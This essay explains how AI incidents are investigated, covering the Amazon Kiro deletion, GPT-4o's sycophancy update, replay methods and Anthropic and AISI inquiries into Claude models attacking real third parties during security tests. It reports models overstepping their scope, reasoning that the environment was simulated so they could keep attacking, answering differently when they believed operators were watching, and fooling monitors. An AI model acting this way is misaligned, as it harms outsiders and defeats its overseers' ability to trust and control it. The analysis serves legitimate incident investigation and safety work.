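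The permissions pass the counterfactual test, because without them the agent could not have deleted the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent's choice also passes, because the engineer, given the same permissions, would quite possibly have repaired the system without deleting it. User error and AI error could therefore both have contributed, contrary to the claim of "user error, not AI error."

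Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo accepts this but points out that an AI agent made the error, not a person. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were risky for anyone to have. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would have to compare how often Kiro and Amazon's engineers choose deletion when facing the same problem.

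Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents pursue goals in ways that people would not. He gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke through security measures to complete a test. We would call a colleague who did that unreasonable. Companies can give engineers broad permissions partly because they expect them to be reasonable, and an agent given the same permissions may not deserve the same trust.

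Amazon is both the provider and the deployer of Kiro, so the error was Amazon's under either explanation. But Amazon's explanation is the one that would not worry other companies considering Kiro. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to want the evidence. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company's internal report is not public, and the newspaper's account relies on four unnamed people.

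Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting in March 2026. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The edit may have corrected a mistake. An investigator would ask who made the edit and what new evidence they had.

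### The update that flattered users

A chatbot can fail even without tools or permissions. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is an example. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's description of the changes it suspected of causing the flattery, which aimed to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

Testing each change alone cannot reveal a problem that only a combination of changes causes. Three changes can appear in seven combinations: each one alone, three pairs, and all three together. Testing only the single changes leaves four combinations untested, including the one users will get.

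Ezell and colleagues note that users may reward answers that are agreeable instead of correct. A test that counts users' approval would then score flattery as an improvement, much as Epic's training data recorded a doctor's suspicion as the start of sepsis. Developers who rely on such a test assume, without checking, that the answers people like also serve them well. They could test for flattery by asking a model each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counting how often the model agrees with both. They would need to run this check on the finished combination of changes, just before release.

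### Where studies find the faults

Single cases can't show how often the fault lies in the model rather than its surroundings. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 705 failures reported by people who ran or adapted open models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families on their own computers. Two researchers labelled each report independently. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

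| Where the cause lay | All 705 failures | 431 crashes | 239 cases of wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory | 45% | 53% | 29% |
| The user's settings or commands | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Data and number formats | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| Defects in the software | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| Unknown | 3% | 4% | 0% |

(The first column also includes 35 cases in which the system froze or ran slowly.)

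The environment and the user's settings account for 71% of all failures but 58% of the cases of wrong output. The second figure is more relevant to most AI incidents, where the system keeps running and does the wrong thing, but it is still hard to apply to a product like Replit's, whose users never install the model. The sample also ends in April 2025, and no main category covers a correctly installed model that makes a bad decision.

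Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied the software around agents. They collected 13,602 reports and repairs from 40 projects and examined 385 of them closely. The most common cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, such as when a model's output lacked the structure the next program required. Another 21.9% came from changes in software the agent depended on. Of the 145 practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% said the categories covered the faults they had encountered.

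These numbers cover what programmers repair. Shah and colleagues removed reports of user mistakes, such as setting up the software incorrectly, so their sample would rarely include a deployer's false assumption. If Crane had reported the overpowered token to one of these projects, the researchers might well have discarded the report as a user mistake.

Cemri and colleagues' 2025 MAST taxonomy classifies how multi-agent systems fail. Shah and colleagues write that it emphasises coordination problems but does not connect them to particular components. The practitioners who reviewed Shah and colleagues' taxonomy suggested refinements on coordination, so the two taxonomies probably complement each other. An investigator could use MAST to describe how a group of agents failed, and Shah and colleagues' categories to look for the component responsible.

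Definitions affect these counts too. *When Agents Fail* (2026) classifies asking a chat model to generate an image as a "model bug". The model was never able to do this, so the case could equally count as a false assumption by the deployer. Comparing the share of failures that different studies attribute to "the model" therefore requires checking what each study includes.

### When to fix the prompt

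Rewording the prompt and stopping there is the quickest response to an AI failure, but tianpan.co's *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy* argues that this usually leaves the real cause in place, and that "the prompt is almost never the root cause". It cites Yu and colleagues' figures as evidence that most production incidents begin elsewhere. But that study can't show how often prompts are to blame, because it covered people trying to run models on their own machines and had no main category for prompts.

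The two deletions are better evidence for the argument, because Lemkin had repeatedly forbidden changes and PocketOS's agent had safety rules. Clearer wording might have made the deletions less likely, but both companies needed a safeguard that would work even when the agent did not follow its instructions.

Sometimes the prompt is the cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues trace this to a change to its system prompt, which added instructions on how to respond on a political topic. The obvious fix was to reverse the change, but xAI would also need to ask how it got through. Similarly, if the online shop never told its agent about the refund policy, the shop should add the policy to the prompt.

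Changing the prompt is reasonable when the agent lacked information or had bad instructions, and when an occasional failure would do little harm, so "almost never" is too strong. If the action must never happen, changing the prompt is the wrong correction, and the investigator should find out what gave the agent the power to take that action and why nothing stopped it.

### Extra work that nobody reports

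Some mismatches never lead to a deleted database, because employees quietly make up for them. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, studied how developers misjudge what workers need. They surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about the traits, such as speed or explainability, that an AI system should have for particular tasks. They then used a language model to judge whether the wrong trait had contributed to each of 214 workplace incidents in a public database. By that assessment, it had contributed to 179 of them (84%).

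That figure is less informative than it looks. The most common problem was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. Almost any wrong answer can be described as imprecise, so calling it a mismatch does little to explain why the system failed. The researchers also attributed about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers, but they inferred this from the survey, and the developers they asked had not necessarily built any of the systems involved.

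One of the more specific and useful findings is that human resources staff wanted systems that could explain decisions about employees, while developers gave more weight to speed. Amazon's automated system for managing Flex delivery drivers judged them mainly on punctuality. It penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic and weather, and some lost their work unfairly. A developer who asked human resources staff what they need to know before dismissing someone might have learned that the reason for a delay matters.

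The database consists mostly of incidents that reached the news, so it leaves out cases in which workers fix the output themselves. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues cite research by Fox and colleagues, who call this extra labour "patchwork". They also cite a study in which language models summarised clinical reports in a structure that was too rigid for the clinicians.

The time staff spend patching a tool's output is easy to overlook. Suppose a tool writes 40 summaries a day and saves a nurse five minutes of writing on each, but the nurse spends six minutes correcting each one. The hospital loses 40 minutes of nursing time a day, while its usage figures show frequent use and no incidents.

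An investigator can look for patchwork by comparing the tool's drafts with the versions staff finally use, and by asking staff what they do before they trust an answer. This is worth doing even when the corrections seem to take little time, because the staff who make them are also a safeguard. If managers see a clean record and give those staff other work, the errors that staff used to catch will start reaching patients.

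## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the failure

Investigators test a suspected cause of an AI agent's failure by replaying the run repeatedly, with and without a single change, and comparing how often the failure returns. An engineer can test a worn valve by replacing it and checking whether the fault disappears, but one good run from an AI agent proves little because its behaviour varies anyway. The unchanged runs are essential because the original failure was only one run and may have been a fluke.

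Suppose the online shop suspects its agent split the £240 refund because nobody had told it the refund policy. An engineer restores the conversation to the moment after the payment tool rejected the full amount. She replaces the tool with an imitation, so no money moves, and runs the agent ten times. It splits the refund in eight of the runs. She then adds the policy to the prompt and runs the agent ten more times. This time it splits the refund in three.

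That looks like a clear improvement, but chance could still explain it. The agent split the refund in 11 of the 20 runs. If the policy made no difference, those 11 could have fallen anywhere among the 20, and there are 167,960 possible arrangements. In 5,860 of them, at least eight of the 11 fall in the first ten runs. Another 5,860 are at least as lopsided in the other direction. The chance of a gap this wide is therefore

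(5,860 + 5,860) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.07.

This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a result below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck. Ten runs of each version are too few to tell here. If the engineer ran each version 40 times and got the same proportions, 32 against 12, the result would be about 0.00001. She could also estimate the size of the drop, roughly 30 to 70 percentage points. Since the agent still split the refund in 12 runs, she would know that the missing policy was not the only cause.

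Testing a correction for a rare failure takes many more runs. If an agent fails in 2% of runs and the correction stops the failure altogether, the engineer would need about 300 runs with the correction and 300 without it to show the effect (six failures against none, p ≈ 0.03). Restarting from a later point, where the failure is more common, takes fewer runs. But by then the record contains the agent's own earlier steps, which may be part of the cause.

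More runs don't fix every kind of error. An engineer who tests 20 irrelevant changes can expect about one of them to pass a 0.05 test by luck, so she should repeat any promising result on fresh runs. All the runs from one recorded point also share the same customer, coat and conversation, so even hundreds of them would give a precise rate for that conversation but little evidence about others.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

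In 2026, replays led Anthropic to revise a reasonable first explanation of its models' behaviour. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its security tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

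All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its intended target, searched for it and broke into another company's systems, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

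Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) It had decent evidence for this: the prompt said the models were offline, their task was to attack, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

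Some facts in the same report fitted the diagnosis less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers correctly showed the year as 2026. Anthropic published the diagnosis a week after it began the search. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said about them.

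### What the replays changed

For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers edited the transcripts at chosen points, had the models continue from there, and counted how often they still took the harmful action. When a rerun lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so the reruns did not attack any real systems.

The experiment on Opus 4.7 is a good example for other investigators because it separates two explanations. The model might have continued because it did not realize the company was real, or because it thought it had permission. The researchers tested each explanation with a different kind of evidence.

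| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made no difference because the model already believed it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect, and most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. The false belief that mattered was therefore about permission. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of unprompted reruns.

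The reruns made the research model look worse than it had in July. When researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the run that had encouraged Anthropic was probably lucky. Anthropic does not know how often the model would stop in a longer run. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰), but if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop.

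The researchers got much better results when they changed the instructions to say that the research model could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, it then gave up within four turns of losing its target. The lack of a permitted way to stop therefore looks like one of the causes, and it is easy to fix.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. The researchers reran it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. In about 11% of the unedited reruns, it mentioned that its target might be real. Adding evidence such as genuine certificate information raised that to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. Only a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of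 reruns.

When the last thing Mythos 5 read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of reruns. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The experiment covered only a few turns, but it gives reason to doubt that a rule at the top of a prompt will still have much effect after hundreds of actions.

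### Whether Mythos 5 misread the evidence

Anthropic's September diagnosis added two faults in the models to the configuration error. One is recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when it could do harm. The other is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies what the model is doing. The replays are good evidence of recklessness, since Mythos 5 acted much the same when it acknowledged that the target might be real, but bias is harder to establish.

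The most striking evidence for the suspected cause comes from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the output as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the output as real for about 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated for 72% and did not address whether it was real for the rest.

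But this comparison changes several things at once. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, and the copies had not read the prompt that said there was no internet. A careful person whose employer had told them that everything was simulated would also tend to interpret an ambiguous sign as part of the simulation. Part of the gap may therefore come from misplaced trust in Anthropic's prompt.

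Follow-up questions suggest that trust in the prompt does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of its answers, although it had read the same prompt. By the time it published, that share had fallen almost to zero, even though the model had since gathered more evidence that the internet was real.

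The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would see, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity for signs of unspoken doubt, but they consider those results inconclusive on their own.

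Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, so the configuration error passes the counterfactual test. The choice of model also passes, at least sometimes. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined the next step about 23% of the time, the later Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never declined in reruns of the research model's transcript, so an investigator who had replayed only one of the incidents could have reached the wrong conclusion about that model.

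### Rebuilding the situation from the beginning

A replay from the middle of a transcript makes a model continue an attack that it, or another model, has already begun. To avoid this, Anthropic built new exercises on a simulated internet that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The AI system running the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise. The gap between Mythos 5 and the later models is far too wide to be chance, but the two-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is not meaningful.

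In a separate incident in July 2026, during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the project of a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had switched internet access on deliberately, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Because the access was deliberate, the misunderstanding with Irregular can't explain those 9 runs.

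Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to change the model's evidence gradually. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

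These results resemble those for Opus 4.7. Both models responded much more to a prohibition than to evidence that a real person or company was on the other end. Deployers who assume that an agent will work out whom it must not harm therefore have a reason to write the prohibition down. They also have a reason to enforce it by other means, since 3 in 25 is still 12%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The last two figures are far below Anthropic's 31% and 33%, but the scenarios differed, and Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity. Both studies found a much higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the later models, and that comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

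### The case the first search missed

Anthropic's first search covered the runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents to find those runs, and the agents missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. During the run, it tried seven more times to end the exercise and also broke into a third party's machine. This is only one case, but it fits the finding that the research model would give up when it had a working way to do so.

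Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same partner had built all four evaluations. The incidents therefore shared a cause outside the models, so they are not four independent signs that Claude tends to attack strangers.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

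This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The reviewer could also have missed incidents by believing what the models wrote. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A search of transcripts for incidents should therefore include at least one pass without the model's reasoning.

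### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also tried to trace the biased reasoning to how it trained its models, and found no single root cause. It did find mild versions of this reasoning in training, such as arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. If training had rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common over time. For Mythos 5, its frequency fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training.

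In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that training so often in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

The best lead came from repeating part of the training with a change. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. After the incidents, researchers resumed training from a copy saved midway through and added more of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic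 had chosen.

Anthropic now describes leaving the exercises out as a mistake. Their absence plausibly contributed to the failure, but the retraining was not a clean test of the original decision. The retrained model practised on a broader set of exercises than Anthropic had ready at the time, and the training of the version Anthropic chose had also penalised unnecessary questions to the user.

Almost everything known about these causes comes from Anthropic. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the incident dates and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026.

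Readers could easily mistake other reviews of Anthropic that METR has published since September for this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In the incident inquiry, METR could choose its own points in the transcripts and repeat the replays, which it did in neither of these reviews. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident.

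### When the model notices, or the edit does too much

A replay works only if the model behaves as it would have in the original situation, but a model may notice that it is being tested. In 89% of its runs in AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident replays.

A model that believes nothing in a scenario is real may attack more freely than it otherwise would. In every run of Anthropic's rebuilt exercises that had severe harm, the model said that either the whole environment or just the people in it were fake. The models were right, which makes their behaviour harder to condemn. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, while the later Claude models raised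 it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 60% to 1% or less reflects better behaviour and how much reflects better detection of tests.

An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. Anthropic's researchers inserted a sentence into the research model's reasoning at the point where it had originally stopped. The model stopped in every rerun when the sentence stated that the environment was real, and in none when it stated that the environment was simulated. But a neutral sentence, which should have had no effect, produced a rate of 14%, compared with 5.5% when they inserted nothing. Some of any inserted sentence's effect may therefore come from the insertion itself. The fair comparison for an edited transcript is one with a neutral edit of the same kind in the same place.

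Even the unedited version can differ from the original. AISI's incident summary misleadingly called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones before they added any clarifications. That was sensible for their question, but it means none of their runs repeated the incident exactly.

The wording of a question also matters. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Both teams also used AI models to classify the results. Anthropic trusts its comparisons between conditions more than its absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

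### Finding the faulty step automatically

Investigators also have to decide where to start a replay. The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions, so replaying 40 times from each would take 75,240 reruns. Researchers have therefore tried using AI to read the record of a failure and identify the step that caused it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. The task is to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step (the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success). The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

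Results improved later that year when researchers used counterfactual reasoning. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) had a model consider what would have happened if an earlier step had been different. This raised its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from about 17% to 47% for the automatically generated systems in Who&When, and from 12% to 29% for the more complex hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained on failures that were labelled partly by replaying them. The model did better on the benchmark than much larger general-purpose models.

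These scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better. But the benchmark's correct answers come from people who read the logs and judged which step was decisive. Even a high score would show only that a model agrees with those people, who could not be certain that correcting the step would have made the task succeed.

Automatic attribution is still useful for shortlisting suspected causes. If it narrowed 1,881 actions to five, an investigator could test each one by replaying the failure 40 times with that action corrected and 40 times without the correction. That takes 400 runs, and it would be worthwhile even if four of the five suggestions were wrong.

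## Dividing responsibility between provider and deployer

Finding the causes of a failure does not settle who is responsible for it. In the online shop's cause graph, the customer's request for a full refund passes the counterfactual test, because the agent would have sent no money without it, but nobody would blame a customer for asking. People can also be to blame for something that made no difference. An inspector who signs off on an inspection without doing it has done wrong, even if the inspection would have found nothing.

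Responsibility depends on what each party owed to others, what it could reasonably have known and what it had the power to change. Accident boards leave these judgements to others, such as courts and regulators. International aviation rules make prevention the sole aim of an accident investigation and exclude apportioning blame or liability, partly because witnesses who fear punishment say less. In 2021, separately from the crash investigations, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud over what it had told the FAA about MCAS.

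### What blameless review gains and what it can hide

Many software companies review their failures in a similar way. In a blameless review, investigators assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and the company doesn't punish honest mistakes. The shop's reviewer might then admit that she only skims the list of payments. If the shop gives her an hour for 300 payments, she has 12 seconds for each. If the shop fired her instead, it would never learn this and would give her replacement the same list.

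The main objection to blameless reviews is that they can protect the people who set the conditions. "The process lacked a check on order totals" is a true finding, but it leaves out the manager who gave the reviewer 300 payments and an inadequate list. The manager had more control than the reviewer and so has more to gain when everyone is forgiven equally.

This is a good argument against vague reports but a weaker one against blameless interviews, because a review can record who made each decision, what they knew and why, and leave any penalty to someone else. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, wants OpenAI to record the evidence and reasons behind any decision to restart its tests. He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a technical problem became a reason to accept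 the next. A written record of each decision would make that pattern easier to spot and show who had the authority to stop it.

### The person nearest the failure

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the system's makers and its reputation.

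An investigator can check for this by asking whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the failure. The shop's reviewer had authority but no order totals and very little time, so she fits Elish's description well. The operator of Uber's car in Tempe is a harder case. She could see the road and take over the controls, so her inattention was a cause, but Uber's poor supervision contributed too. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She may have taken more than her share of the blame, even though she was partly at fault.

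Rules that require human oversight can create moral crumple zones by putting a person in charge in name only. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act offers some protection against this. Organisations that use high-risk AI must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The article does not mention time, which the shop's reviewer lacked most.

### Air Canada's chatbot

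A company can also try to pass the blame to its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the discount within a week and did not get it.

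The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that an airline employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to its link to the airline's policy. Air Canada had apparently assumed either that the chatbot's answers would match the policy or that customers would check them. The answers did not always match, and the tribunal considered it unreasonable to expect customers to check, because they had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

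Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

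To win, Moffatt had to establish that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Rivers accepted all of this. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but never submitted them. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost 979.48 with the discount, so the damages were

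1,630.36 − 979.48 = 650.88 dollars.

Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

The tribunal never found out why the chatbot was wrong, and did not need to. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the cause may have been an out-of-date script or an answer that a language model made up. Paying Moffatt would not have fixed either problem. The ruling leaves open whether an outside supplier, if there was one, should repay the airline. Business Law Today points out that the ruling was not a court decision, so it is a useful warning to deployers but a weak precedent.

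### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Many duties in the AI Act apply before anything has gone wrong. Most of those relevant to a mismatch between a system's design and its deployers' assumptions cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The dividing line is the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. According to the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, an investigator can find that purpose in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. Investigators should therefore keep the sales material as well as the manual, because a provider whose salespeople promised that software could reject applicants without a human check would struggle to call that use unintended.

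Providers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose a provider designs a tool that scores job applications to help recruiters decide which to read first. Busy recruiters may start rejecting low-scoring applicants without reading their applications. The provider should have considered that risk, even though the recruiters are misusing the tool.

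| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | No |
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Supply instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks | No |
| 25 | Anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose | Take on the provider's duties | No |
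| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs | No |
| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | On paper only |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Assess and reduce those risks; report serious incidents | Yes |

Under Article 26, deployers must keep logs under their control for at least six months. That is much better than 30 days, but it may not be enough. Anthropic's staff found the company's fourth known incident in August 2026, seven months after it happened in January, and a deployer that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then. If deployers have reason to think even correct use creates a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

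A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, a company that makes a general-purpose chatbot rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties for that system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must then share known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

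That exception addresses a concern in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that companies outside high-risk areas may have to support their customers' compliance. It seems fair to the chatbot's maker, but it does little for job applicants, because a recruiter who ignores the restriction has all the duties and no right to the information needed to carry them out.

Article 73 gives a provider 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Deployers who discover a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authorities.

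### What applies in December 2026

Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, Articles 9, 13, 25 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

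Article 73, which covers incident reports, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the amended timetable does not list it among the postponed provisions. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are postponed, so providers have nothing to report under it yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports too. On either reading, a European hospital or employer investigating a failure today must rely on its contract and on other laws to get information from the provider.

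Once the duties apply, evidence of a mismatch may be split between two regulators. The amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems whose model comes from the same company or group as the system itself, with some exceptions. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that group. The AI Office and a national authority would have to share their evidence to compare what a provider built with what a deployer assumed.

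### Root cause analysis in the code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, describes these duties in more detail.

Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the code's third draft called for a "root cause analysis" without specifying how to do one or what information to use. The final version, from July 2025, is a little more specific. It calls for the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed, but it still prescribes no method. Because it starts from the model's outputs, a company could describe those thoroughly and say little about why its staff let a test continue.

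The code's timetable suits an investigation better than a single deadline would. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A two-day report can hardly contain more than a timeline, but the final deadline leaves time for replays.

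### The Commission's inquiries

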